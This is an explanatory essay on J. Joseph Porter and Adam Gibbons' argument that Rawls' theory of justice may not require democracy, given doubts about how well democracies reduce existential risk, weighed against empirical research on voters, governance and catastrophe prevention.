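# J. Joseph Porter on existential risk and equal political liberty

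## Who is J. Joseph Porter, and what does the paper claim?

In *Existential risk and equal political liberty* (2024), the philosophers J. Joseph Porter and Adam F. Gibbons argue that justice may not require democracy. They point out that nobody knows which political system best protects humanity from extinction or permanent ruin, and that there are reasons to doubt it is always democracy. They base their argument on the theory of John Rawls (1921–2002), the American philosopher who held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that equal political rights are among the first things a just society owes its citizens.

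### The authors and the article

Porter works in political philosophy, ethics, and philosophy, politics and economics (PPE). Porter studied philosophy and religion at Harvard, received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2022, and then taught for two years at DePauw University in Indiana. In August 2024 Porter joined the Benson Center for the Study of Western Civilization at the University of Colorado Boulder as an associate teaching professor. Porter's curriculum vitae, hosted by the university and dating from about the end of 2024, lists the article as the only publication, along with eleven works in progress, several of them also about democracy. Gibbons is an assistant professor of philosophy at Lingnan University in Hong Kong and a fellow of the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre, and is interested in comparing how well different institutions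 handle problems such as existential risk.

Porter and Gibbons presented the argument online on 22 October 2021, at the PPE Society's *Rust Belt PPE Workshop*, while Porter was still a doctoral student and Gibbons was at Rutgers. Their commentator was Brian Kogelmann of the University of Maryland, who had argued for more radical changes to Rawls' principles. In their workshop abstract, they doubted whether democracies "optimally" reduce existential risk. In the peer-reviewed article, which the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* put online on 31 July 2024, they doubted only whether democracy *always* minimizes it. The later wording is easier to defend, because someone could accept it and still think democracy is the best system for most countries.

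### What Rawls' theory requires

Rawls wanted principles for a society's main institutions, including its constitution, economy and legal order. To find them, he proposed a thought experiment called the original position, in which representatives of each citizen, or "parties", meet to agree on principles of justice that will govern their society permanently. A "veil of ignorance" prevents them from knowing whom they represent. According to the entry *John Rawls* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties do not know the citizens' race, gender, wealth, talents or religion, the society's political system, or which generation in its history the citizens belong to. They do know general facts about human life, including the uncontroversial findings of economics and psychology. Because a party could be representing anyone, it cannot rig the principles in one person's favour, and Rawls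 considered whatever the parties would agree to under these conditions to be fair.

The parties' ignorance of which generation they belong to matters a good deal for Porter and Gibbons. According to the encyclopedia's companion entry, *Original Position*, Rawls had the parties assume in the revised edition of his book that all earlier generations followed the same principles they are choosing. So a party has to ask which rules its ancestors should have followed.

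Rawls held that the parties would settle on two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to what Rawls, in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), called "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", compatible with similar liberties for all. He specified these liberties by a list:

- freedom of thought and liberty of conscience;
- the political liberties and freedom of association;
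- the freedoms that go with the liberty and integrity of the person;
- the rights and liberties that belong to the rule of law.

The second principle permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions. People with the same talents and willingness to use them must have the same chances, whatever family they come from (fair equality of opportunity). The inequalities must also benefit the least advantaged as much as possible (the difference principle). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference principle with four imaginary economies, in which the poorest group earns 10,000, 12,000, 30,000 and 20,000. The principle requires choosing the third, although the richest group would earn 500,000 in the fourth and only 150,000 in the third.

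The principles come in a strict order. Equal liberties take priority over everything in the second principle, and within the second principle fair opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. A government may not trade away a basic liberty for prosperity, even if the people who lose the liberty become richer as a result. For example, Rawls says a state cannot deny some groups equal political liberties on the grounds that they might use them to block policies needed for economic growth. A government may limit a basic liberty only to protect other basic liberties. Porter and Gibbons therefore need to argue that limiting equal political liberty would protect other basic liberties, not just that a less democratic country would be better run.

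They find it in what Rawls called the two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means being able to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which means being able to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes a life worth living. For Rawls, anyone who has both powers to a minimum degree counts as an equal citizen, and the basic liberties protect the conditions people need to develop and use them.

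Porter and Gibbons want to remove equal political liberty from the list of basic liberties. It covers the equal right to vote, to hold office and to take part in politics. Rawls gave it extra protection by also requiring its "fair value", meaning that citizens with similar gifts and motivation should have similar chances of influencing an election whether they are rich or poor. Yet he was less sure than one might expect about why it belonged on the list. One liberal tradition values political liberty less than freedom of conscience, and Rawls granted that the role of political liberty is "perhaps largely instrumental in preserving the other liberties." He answered that political liberties can still be basic if they are essential institutional means of securing the rest.

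That answer is open to challenge, because if equal votes owe their priority to what they protect, then whether they protect it best is partly a question of fact. Rawls had other arguments for political equality, so this challenge alone would not refute him. He had also allowed for this kind of proposal. He claimed that the parties would prefer his two principles to a short list of traditional alternatives such as utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the best arrangement is the one that produces the most welfare), not that the principles would beat every conceivable rival. He also treated a first list of liberties as a starting point, which one could improve by finding a second list that the parties would prefer. Porter and Gibbons offer a shorter list, and ask whether the parties would have reason to prefer the two principles without equal political liberty but otherwise unchanged.

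### Existential risk in Rawlsian terms

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and from an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a terrible form. Porter and Gibbons adapt the definition to Rawls. For them, an existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise the two moral powers. Their examples of possible causes of extinction include asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A worldwide system of oppression that people could never escape would also be an existential catastrophe, even if it killed nobody.

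Philosophers have not settled on one definition of existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Porter and Gibbons use neither, for good reason. Rawls' parties do not add up value across everyone who will ever live; each looks after the interests of the citizen he or she represents. A definition in terms of total future value would have brought into the original position the kind of summing that Rawls designed it to exclude. Porter and Gibbons can rely instead on the moral powers, which are already part of Rawls' theory and which the dead cannot exercise. This is why they can insist that their argument is not utilitarian.

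The two definitions usually pick out the same events, but not always. Suppose humanity settled forever into small, free, rather poor communities and never achieved anything more. On Ord's definition, that could well be an existential catastrophe, because a great deal of potential would be lost. On the Rawlsian definition it would not be, because people could still treat one another justly and live by their own idea of a good life. Whether a collapse of civilization counts would likewise depend on what life was like for the survivors. Ord's concern is also wider. Convergence Analysis notes in *Are existential risks just about humanity* that he does not mean his focus on humanity to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*, whereas Porter and Gibbons write only about human beings and their capacities.

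Permanent oppression is itself a political outcome, so anyone who compares political systems by this standard has to ask how likely each one is to become a lasting tyranny, as well as how it would prepare for a pandemic.

### Democracy and its possible rivals

Porter and Gibbons use "democracy" to mean any system that grants equal political liberty, which in practice is roughly any system with equal and universal suffrage. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. A country with a free press, independent courts and full religious toleration would not be a democracy in their sense if it reserved the vote for people who had passed an examination.

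That country would be an epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to citizens with more political knowledge. The word is most closely associated with the philosopher Jason Brennan and his book *Against Democracy*. Writing for the blog Page 99 Test (2016), Brennan described three versions: only those who pass a test of basic political knowledge may vote; everyone may vote, but those who pass get extra votes; or panels of experts can veto what a democratic legislature decides. According to the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics's description of the book, Brennan also wants to experiment to find out whether such a system would do better. Porter and Gibbons add an attempt to reach the same conclusion from Rawls's theory by appealing to existential risk.

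Their other main example is lottocracy, in which lawmakers are chosen by lottery instead of election. Alexander Guerrero's scheme, the most detailed, would have twenty legislatures, each made up of 450 randomly selected citizens and responsible for a single area such as health care or trade (Greene 2026, in a review of *Lottocracy*). Porter and Gibbons suggest that such a system might reduce existential risk in some circumstances, since lawmakers who never face re-election have less reason to favour the short term.

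Whether lottocracy is undemocratic is disputed. Guerrero presents it, in the words of the New Books Network, as "a non-electoral version of democracy". That description has some merit, since every citizen has the same chance of a seat, which Guerrero puts at about 12% over a lifetime. Greene finds the defence suspiciously neat, remarking that the only conceptions of political equality Guerrero accepts are the ones that suit lottocracy. The dispute affects the argument from Rawls. If an equal chance of office is enough for political equality, a society could adopt a lottocracy without giving up much of what Rawls wanted to protect, and the case for dropping his requirement would rest more heavily on epistocracy, which plainly treats citizens unequally.

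### How strong the claim is

Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy would always minimize existential risk, given the ignorance and irrationality of voters and the short horizons of elected politicians. They do not claim to know that democracy would fail to do so, or which political system would succeed. By "always" they mean in every society affluent enough for Rawls' two principles to apply. A requirement of justice binds all such societies, so if even some of them would be safer under another liberal system, the requirement would keep them from adopting it.

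The other caveat is that the parties have significant, but not necessarily decisive, reason to drop the requirement of democracy. A significant reason can still be outweighed, just as rain is a reason to stay at home but not a good enough one to miss a friend's wedding. Porter and Gibbons leave aside Rawls' most important argument for political equality, which is that citizens' self-respect, their sense of their own worth, depends in part on having equal public standing. They say in a footnote that they think Rawls' arguments of this type fail, and that existential risk would outweigh them even if they succeeded, but they do not try to prove this there.

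A claim this modest may be too easy to establish. Nearly every requirement of justice gets in the way of something worth having, so it would be surprising if the parties had no reason at all to drop this one. The argument therefore depends on the word "significant", which Porter and Gibbons take fairly strongly, holding that their considerations "cannot be easily outweighed". That seems right as far as the stakes go. But the weight of the reason also depends on how likely another system is to do better, and by how much, and they estimate neither.

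They recommend political experimentalism, the view that justice should permit trials of some liberal systems that are not democratic. Any such system must satisfy all of Rawls' other requirements, including liberty of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, which excludes every dictatorship. A society could still keep democracy without injustice. They do not deny that today's democracies outperform today's authoritarian states. They compare democracy with liberal non-democracies, most of which nobody has yet built, so there is no record of performance to compare with democracy's.

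## Is democracy bad at preventing existential catastrophe?

Porter and Gibbons' doubt about democracy rests on the factual premise that voters and elected politicians handle existential risk badly. They start with what these risks have in common, then turn to research on how democracies make decisions.

### What the risks are like

Porter and Gibbons describe most existential risks as remote, individually improbable and complex. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity may not arrive for several million years. Ord puts the chance of an existentially catastrophic stellar explosion in the next century at one in a billion. Such dangers are easy to ignore one at a time, but Ord puts the total existential risk over the same century at about one in six.

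Their example of a complex risk is misaligned artificial intelligence, meaning AI whose values conflict with human ones. They think nobody can understand this risk adequately without a good grasp of computer science, decision theory and other demanding subjects. They mention AI only once more, to say that people still dispute whether misaligned AI is an existential risk at all. Their argument does not require more discussion of AI, because asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics are uncontroversial examples of existential risks.

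Leaving AI out, however, would lower Ord's total from one in six to roughly one in fourteen, if the risks are independent. He puts the risk from AI at one in ten. Porter and Gibbons's argument allows for the lower figure, since they think any generation would worry about a total within a factor of ten of Ord's.

The claim about remoteness is less secure. Most of Ord's total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which could strike within the lifetimes of people who vote today. The natural disasters on the list are remote, but they add little to it. A voter can therefore want protection from most of the risk without caring about people living a million years from now.

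Nobody can directly test which political system best prevents existential catastrophes, because after the first one it would be too late to learn from it. Porter and Gibbons instead ask how well a system promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general, and infer from that how it would handle existential risk. They accept that this method cannot settle the matter. One reason for caution is that a government can be bad at ordinary politics and still delegate a technical job well. For example, many democracies leave interest rates to central banks, although few voters understand monetary policy.

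### Ignorance, irrationality and short-termism

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic explanation of why voters know so little about politics. Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth $10,000 to a voter, whose vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Voting correctly is then worth a tenth of a cent, too little to justify a minute's reading. It is therefore rational for each voter to stay ignorant, even if everyone suffers as a result. Politicians then have a reason to offer what poorly informed voters want. The calculation assumes that voters consider only their own gains, and a voter who cared about the whole country would have a much stronger reason to become informed.

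Bryan Caplan, another economist, extended the idea to what he calls rational irrationality. A driver who wrongly believes that a car's brakes work will suffer for the mistake, but a voter who holds a comforting political falsehood suffers almost no consequences, since one vote rarely changes the outcome. The voter may even lose friends by giving the belief up. Some beliefs of this kind directly concern global risks. In a study that UC Irvine described in 2026, Billet and colleagues found that people who thought divine forces control the end of the world were less likely to support preventive measures. But people who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action, so unusual beliefs do not always make voters complacent.

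Porter and Gibbons suggest that democracy's most important weakness may be short-termism. Part of it is psychological and would affect any political system, because people everywhere prefer certain benefits now to uncertain ones later. Elections add to it, because politicians seeking re-election gain from visible benefits today and can pass the burdens to later generations, who have no vote. Many politicians also depend on money from organisations that want quick results.

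This incentive remains strong even when a catastrophe would kill current voters. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of about 1.85% per decade that a catastrophe kills at least five billion people. That is less than 1% in a four-year term. A politician who does nothing will almost certainly leave office before a catastrophe happens, while one who funds prevention has to defend the spending without a visible benefit to point to. So short-termism supports the premise better than voter ignorance does.

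### What citizens want

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that people recognize the danger and care about it, which one would not expect if voters' ignorance were the main obstacle. Their five online studies had 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. In an earlier survey of 80 experts, the median was 6%. American participants also thought the world should spend a median of 11% of its income on reducing the risk, compared with the 2% they believed it was spending.

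They were less willing to put extinction ahead of everyday problems. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The median American said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority, and in China the median was 40%.

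Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In one, they first asked some participants how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants gave extinction about the same priority relative to other issues as a control group did. In the other, they spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training didn't change people's priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

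These results partly support Porter and Gibbons, because people whose priorities stay the same when their reasons change are not choosing quite as rational choice theory recommends. But the samples were small and not nationally representative, and ranking health care above preventing extinction is not obviously a mistake. Answers were also similar in China, which is not a democracy, so these attitudes do not seem to come from living in one. In another study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), 78% of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad, and participants on average rated work to prevent it as more important to fund than other areas of government. Shulman and Thornley cite a result from the same research that suggests opinions can change. Prompting people to think about long-term consequences raised the share who considered extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction,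 from 23% to 50%.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments could do much more without asking voters to care about distant generations. They propose a ten-year American programme of pandemic defences, nuclear risk reduction and AI safety research, costing less than $400 billion, and test it with the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use:

1. They assume the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
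2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the saving is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, comfortably more than the cost.

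About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The first step is the weakest, and they support it mainly by saying that it seems plausible. But it is a modest assumption, since it requires the programme to cut the risk they estimate for the decade by only about 5%, and the programme would still break even if it achieved a little over 60% of that reduction.

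If Shulman and Thornley are right, American democracy is failing to fund measures that would benefit its own voters. They blame obstacles much like those Porter and Gibbons describe, including widespread ignorance of the risks and politicians' lack of incentives to address them. But they think campaigners can overcome these obstacles, as environmentalists overcame similar ones over about six decades.

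Shulman and Thornley also give a reason to doubt that a non-democratic system could do much better than a well-run democracy. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. Yet Shulman and Thornley think such a government would reduce existential risk only slightly more than one guided by cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures come first and later ones add less. In their example, two safeguards would each halve a 1% risk if used alone, but once the first has cut it to 0.5%, the second removes only another 0.25 percentage points. If returns diminish this steeply, the advantage Porter and Gibbons hope to find in another system may be small.

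### Can ignorant voters decide well together?

Defenders of "epistemic democracy", the view that democracies tend to make good decisions, reply that a group can be wiser than its members. Some appeal to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. If 1,001 people vote sincerely and independently on a question with two possible answers, and each voter has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 such voters, it will be right about 98% of the time.

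The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter has a 49% chance of being right, a majority of the 1,001 will be right only about 26% of the time, and a majority of the 10,001 only about 2%. Porter and Gibbons think voters are probably right less than half the time on many important questions, including existential risk, and they cite Caplan's evidence of systematic errors about economics. They cite no measurement of how often voters are right about existential risk itself. Their better point is that ballots rarely offer a choice about it. The theorem is about choosing between two answers, so it does not help when neither candidate mentions pandemics. Real voters also copy one another. If all 1,001 followed the same newspaper, the majority would be right only as often as the newspaper.

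Another defence of democracy is that a large, diverse group can sometimes solve problems better than a small group of experts, because its members know different things and make different mistakes. Porter and Gibbons accept this, but say that the members need a minimum of competence, and that the available evidence suggests democratic electorates lack it. They add that some small expert groups might do better anyway.

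The answer depends partly on how reliable the experts are. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* urges scholars of existential risk to be open about the moral and empirical assumptions in their analyses and to make the field's judgements more democratic. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on societal collapse, has also argued that ordinary people should have more say over the technologies that shape their future, according to Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026). If expert estimates depend on contested values, knowing more facts does not settle whose judgement should prevail. Experts may still do better on narrower technical questions, such as how to detect a new pathogen.

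Voters can also take shortcuts, such as following a party or commentator they trust. Porter and Gibbons answer that parties often pander to voters' mistakes and that the media sometimes spread falsehoods. Identifying reliable sources takes the same effort that voters wanted to avoid, so many choose sources that entertain or agree with them. This is a fair criticism of shortcuts as a general remedy, although following a reliable source takes much less effort than studying virology.

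### The record of existing governments

Most comparisons of existing countries favour democracy. In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) studied more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. They measured "long-term benevolence" using six indicators: equality in health, equality in education, spending on public goods, and three aspects of how political leaders justify policies and treat counterarguments. Democracies scored more than 0.85 standard deviations higher in every decade, after adjusting for other differences between countries.

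Economic growth varied far more among autocracies than among democracies, which might suggest that a few autocrats are exceptionally far-sighted. Millemaci and colleagues found no such pattern for long-term benevolence. For any given score, the share of democracies above it was at least as large as the share of autocracies. Singapore was the only autocracy among the top twenty countries in the 2010s. However, none of the indicators concerns catastrophic risk, and one would expect democracies to respect counterarguments almost by definition.

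Florian Jehn's review *Democratic Resilience* (2024) addresses the subject more directly. Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada publish national risk assessments that cover some global hazards. Jehn knows of no similar documents from non-democracies, though secret ones may exist. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, and New Zealand's assessment drew harsh criticism after its release. Jehn also points out that established democracies rarely or never fight each other, which matters for nuclear war. Tomz and Weeks found in opinion polls in Britain and the United States that support for attacking a country developing nuclear weapons was around 20 to 40% lower when the country was a democracy.

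Permanent oppression is also an existential catastrophe, but Jehn reports some encouraging evidence. Nord and colleagues found that 52% of turns towards autocracy since 1900 had reversed within about five years, as had 73% of those in the last 30 years. Democracy therefore seems to recover often, but we can't tell from these figures how a liberal system without equal votes would compare.

Porter and Gibbons reply that liberal institutions such as free trade and the rule of law may explain more of this record than elections do. They also cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who found that democracies do better, if at all, only on environmental problems that are local and technically easy, which existential risks are not.

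Research on Covid-19 partly supports them. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (2025) identifies the rule of law as an important predictor of how many people died, other things equal. *Governance in Crisis* (2025), a review of pandemic governance, reports an argument that the quality of a country's institutions mattered more than whether it was democratic. Democracies with high public trust, such as South Korea and Germany, did better than both autocracies and fragile democracies. Vietnam, a one-party state, had much lower mortality than Italy and Spain. Covid-19 is therefore a weak example of democratic failure, though Porter and Gibbons use it as one. They acknowledge that most non-democracies would also have been terribly unprepared for a deadlier virus.

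The liberal reply is reasonable but hard to test, because countries with independent courts and a free press nearly always hold free elections too. Elections may also help keep courts independent and the press free. Porter and Gibbons are right that a poor record for dictatorships does not show that a liberal epistocracy would do badly, but Millemaci and colleagues' results still give reason to doubt that freeing rulers from elections is enough to make them think further ahead.

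### Would reforming democracy be enough?

Democracies could also try to correct their short-termism. In a report for the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues describe short-term bias in many political systems and discuss remedies such as constitutional provisions for future generations and independent oversight bodies. Porter and Gibbons consider six proposals and doubt that any would always minimize existential risk.

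Two of the reforms work together. A constitution could protect future generations' interests, and an ombudsman could make sure that policymakers respect them. Porter and Gibbons object that these reforms would make politicians care more about the future without making voters better informed. The result might be "ignorant and irrational long-termism", with well-meant policies that do not work.

Two other reforms would give young people more power, either by reserving seats for them in the legislature or by giving their votes extra weight. Even if young people care more about the long term, Porter and Gibbons see no reason to think they are better informed. They add that both reforms violate equal political liberty, so someone who defends democracy as a requirement of justice cannot appeal to them. If the reforms worked, that would be evidence for Porter and Gibbons' own view. A defender might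 answer that everyone is young once, so votes weighted by age even out over a lifetime. But people who were already old when the reform began would never get the extra weight, and citizens would still have unequal votes at any given election.

The remaining two proposals are a legislative chamber of randomly chosen citizens and a body with a specific mandate to represent the young and future generations. Porter and Gibbons think these would best counteract ignorance, because members could hear from experts and deliberate at length. There is some evidence for this. Jehn cites a study of citizens' assemblies on climate change in the European Union, which generally recommended much stricter policies than those of their governments. Porter and Gibbons object that the bodies would have limited, mostly advisory powers, and that a chamber that screened out especially ignorant or irrational citizens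 might do better still. A country could meet the first objection by giving the chamber more power. The second would apply to almost any reform, since one can nearly always imagine a better system, and it is not evidence that screening would help.

Rawls' defenders can also object that Porter and Gibbons describe the wrong society. Rawls wrote his principles for a "well-ordered" society, in which nearly everyone acts justly and supports just institutions, and its citizens would presumably be less ignorant and short-sighted than real voters. Porter and Gibbons agree, but think the difference would be small, because Rawls assumed that even these citizens would have incomplete knowledge and that their judgement would be distorted by "anxiety, bias, and a preoccupation with their own affairs". The comparison should then be between a well-ordered democracy and well-ordered alternatives.

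This answer works better for ignorance than for short-termism. Even a just citizen has only one vote among millions and limited time to study asteroids. But just politicians would be less willing to shift burdens onto people who cannot vote, and Rawls' requirement that rich and poor have similar chances of political influence would remove much of the pressure from donors. So part of the short-termism that Porter and Gibbons find in real democracies comes from injustices that a well-ordered society would have corrected.

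## Why would Rawls' parties decline to require democracy?

The evidence against democracy is mixed, but it leaves some doubt about whether democracy is always the safest system. Porter and Gibbons argue that this doubt is enough to give the parties in the original position a reason not to require it. Their argument has seven steps:

1. The parties know all the well-established general facts that bear on their choice.
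2. They do not know which generation they belong to, so they choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
3. Citizens cannot use their liberties or develop the two moral powers without the basic necessities of life.
4. An existential catastrophe would take these necessities away, and usually people's lives as well. The parties therefore want principles that do not get in the way of preventing one.
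5. It is doubtful whether democracy always minimizes existential risk, and some liberal system without equal votes might do better.
6. If justice requires democracy, no affluent society may adopt such a system, even if it would be safer there.
7. The parties therefore have reason to prefer the experimentalist conception, which is Rawls' two principles without equal political liberty, to the two principles as Rawls wrote them.

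### What the parties know and want

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sets no limit on the parties' knowledge of general facts. Porter and Gibbons need only three such facts: some existential risks are serious, democratic decision-making has known weaknesses, and a liberal system without equal votes might have fewer. The parties do not have to settle how likely each catastrophe is.

But Rawls thought the parties would rather secure their liberties outright than let them depend on the "uncertain and speculative actuarial calculations" that utilitarians need. A defender of democracy could say the same about calculations of existential risk. Porter and Gibbons can answer that the parties don't have to calculate anything, only to notice that nobody knows which system is safest. That is a fair answer, but it makes it hard to tell how much weight their reason should carry.

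Rawls also compared the parties' reasoning to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't help the parties choose a political system, because extinction could happen under any of them. They would have to judge which system makes extinction least likely, and Rawls gave them almost no information about likelihoods.

The second step solves a problem Rawls noticed in his own theory. The parties know they are contemporaries and cannot change whether earlier generations saved for them, so they could agree that nobody owes anything to posterity. Asking what they would want earlier generations to have done prevents this. Rawls used the idea mainly to work out how much each generation should save for the next. He also mentioned natural resources and genetic policy, but never existential risk, and Porter and Gibbons think he expected later generations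 to be better off than earlier ones. The same reasoning extends easily to existential risk, since people who would want their ancestors to have left them working institutions would also want to inherit a low risk of extinction.

For the third step, Porter and Gibbons rely on a remark in Rawls' later book *Political Liberalism*. Rawls allows for a principle, prior even to the equal liberties, that requires a society to meet its citizens' basic needs, at least to the extent necessary for them to understand and use their rights. Porter and Gibbons infer that preventing existential catastrophe matters at least as much.

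This inference may justify giving up too much. Suppose banning some discussion of dangerous viruses would make an engineered pandemic slightly less likely. If survival always came before liberty, the parties would have a reason to give up part of freedom of thought as well. Porter and Gibbons accept that the parties may have reason to reject other requirements if those also hinder prevention. Readers who find that alarming can reply that a small reduction in a small risk, unlike having enough to eat, is not a basic need.

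The argument would hold even if the parties had no concern for future generations, since a risk anywhere near Ord's estimate gives them reason to worry about their own.

### People who may never exist

Porter and Gibbons's argument does not depend on how many people might live in the future, because it is not utilitarian. A party represents one citizen, and so has no reason to think, as a utilitarian might, that extinction would be a thousand times worse if it prevented a thousand times as many happy lives.

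The argument still has to deal with the non-identity problem. Many of our choices affect which people will exist, so it is hard to say that those choices harm them. Extinction is an extreme case, because the later generations it prevents never exist. Someone might therefore object that the parties, who represent a single real generation, have no reason to care about extinction. Porter and Gibbons reply that Rawls based duties to the future on fair cooperation between generations, not on the claims of particular future people. A generation that passes on ever higher risks is not doing its share, whoever its successors turn out to be.

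This reply works for generations that will exist, but it does not show that extinction wrongs people who are never born. Rawls said that the original position is not a gathering of all possible persons. This limit doesn't matter for asteroids and pandemics, since their victims would be real people. It would matter if humanity died out because everyone chose not to have children. That would be an existential catastrophe by Porter and Gibbons' definition, yet it is unclear which citizen's interests the parties would protect by preventing it.

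### From a lame horse to political experimentalism

Porter and Gibbons use an analogy to explain how doubts about democracy can count against requiring it even when nobody has identified anything better. Forrest wants to bet on several horse races of different lengths and kinds, but betting closes in a few minutes, so he cannot inspect all the horses. He sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses could be in even worse condition, but unless Forrest has some reason to think so, he should doubt that the colt is the favourite in every race, or in any.

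The races stand for societies with different climates, economies, religions and customs, which may need different institutions. The casts stand for voter ignorance, voter irrationality and short-termism. Requiring democracy is then like requiring everyone to bet on the colt in every race, a rule one can reject without knowing which horse will win.

The logic is sound, but the example makes the colt seem a worse bet than democracy is. Forrest knows that racehorses are usually healthy, so an injured one is probably slower than the rest. Nobody has similar knowledge about liberal systems without equal votes, because hardly anyone has tried them. Most of the non-democracies that have been observed did worse than democracies. In a closer analogy, every other horse Forrest has seen would also be lame, and the remaining horses would be of a breed that has never raced. He would still have no reason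 to accept a rule requiring him to always bet on the colt, but he would have much less reason to bet against the colt.

Political experimentalism would let societies try alternatives to democracy, including epistocracies, lottocracies, hybrids and systems that nobody has thought of yet, as long as each met all of Rawls' other requirements.

Porter and Gibbons leave a good deal unspecified:

- whether justice requires experiments or only permits them;
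- how gradual the experiments should be, and whether they should take place in local or national government;
- what would count as success, and after how long;
- whether private organisations should run similar experiments.

They argue that a theory of justice cannot settle such details, just as it cannot choose between a presidential and a parliamentary system. That is reasonable for most of the list, but not for the measure of success. If the risk of existential catastrophe is a constant one in six per century, humanity has about a 91% chance of avoiding one for fifty years. Halving the risk would raise that chance to only about 96%. Fifty years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether an experiment had worked. Experimenters would need indirect measures, such as how well a government prepares for pandemics, and people who disagree about politics would probably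 disagree about those too.

Porter and Gibbons find a precedent in Rawls' view of economics. Rawls thought a country's history, traditions and institutions should determine whether it adopts a property-owning democracy, which spreads private ownership of capital widely, or liberal socialism, which combines markets with social ownership of firms. Porter and Gibbons suggest that the best political system may depend on similar things. They admit that the two cases differ in an important way, since Rawls gave several arguments for democracy that do not depend on its results, but no comparable arguments for any economic system.

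The precedent is weaker than this admission suggests. Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism partly because it lets wealth concentrate so much that citizens lose their fair chance of political influence. So he used political equality as one standard for deciding which economic systems a society could choose from. It would be odd to infer that political equality is itself open to choice.

### Would citizens with fewer votes benefit?

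Rawls set out how to justify unequal political liberty. One must take the point of view of the citizens who would have less of it and show that they would accept the inequality in return for better protection of their other liberties.

Rawls' example was John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Passengers let a ship's captain steer because the captain knows more than they do and wants just as much to arrive safely. If governing were like steering a ship, Rawls wrote, "plural voting may be perfectly just". He did not say that the comparison held, and he thought political equality had other benefits, including for citizens' self-respect.

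Porter and Gibbons try to meet this test. They argue that citizens who gave up an equal vote would plausibly gain better protection for their other liberties and their lives. They say in a footnote that such citizens would accept the inequality because it has "no downside". The experimentalist conception keeps fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, which they take to require that any political inequality benefit everyone.

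But nobody can guarantee that an experiment will benefit the people in it. Suppose a country reserves the vote for those who pass an exam, and learns after twenty years that its pandemic defences have become worse. The people who failed the exam have gone without a vote for twenty years and gained nothing. If the difference principle forbids any inequality that does not in fact benefit them, then the country acted unjustly, and it could not have known beforehand whether the trial was permissible. If the principle permits trials that merely might benefit them, then declining to require democracy does have a downside, because they can lose their votes and get nothing in return.

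Porter and Gibbons could say that an expected benefit is enough, since constitutions always rest on predictions and Rawls judged political procedures by their likely results. But Porter and Gibbons would then need evidence that a particular system is likely to help, and doubts about democracy are not evidence of that. If one of ten alternatives to democracy were safer and nine were more dangerous, democracy would not be the safest system, but a country that picked an alternative at random would have a 90% chance of picking a more dangerous one.

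A country's constitution also affects only part of the danger its citizens face. If New Zealand adopted an epistocracy that was excellent at preventing pandemics, New Zealanders could still die in a nuclear winter that other countries caused. They alone would lose political equality, but they would share the benefit with the rest of the world. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that existential risks cross borders and suggest that Rawls' theory of international justice might need revision too, but they do not consider how cross-border risk affects the bargain they offer to citizens with fewer votes.

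It is also unclear whether the difference principle covers votes. In Rawls' final wording, the principle applies to "social and economic inequalities" (reprinted in a course handout, Pomona College 2015). Rawls lets it cover differences in authority and responsibility, such as those between a manager and a clerk, but he puts the right to vote and hold office under the first principle. Porter and Gibbons could reply that once they remove equal political liberty from the first principle, political power becomes another social advantage for the second principle to regulate.

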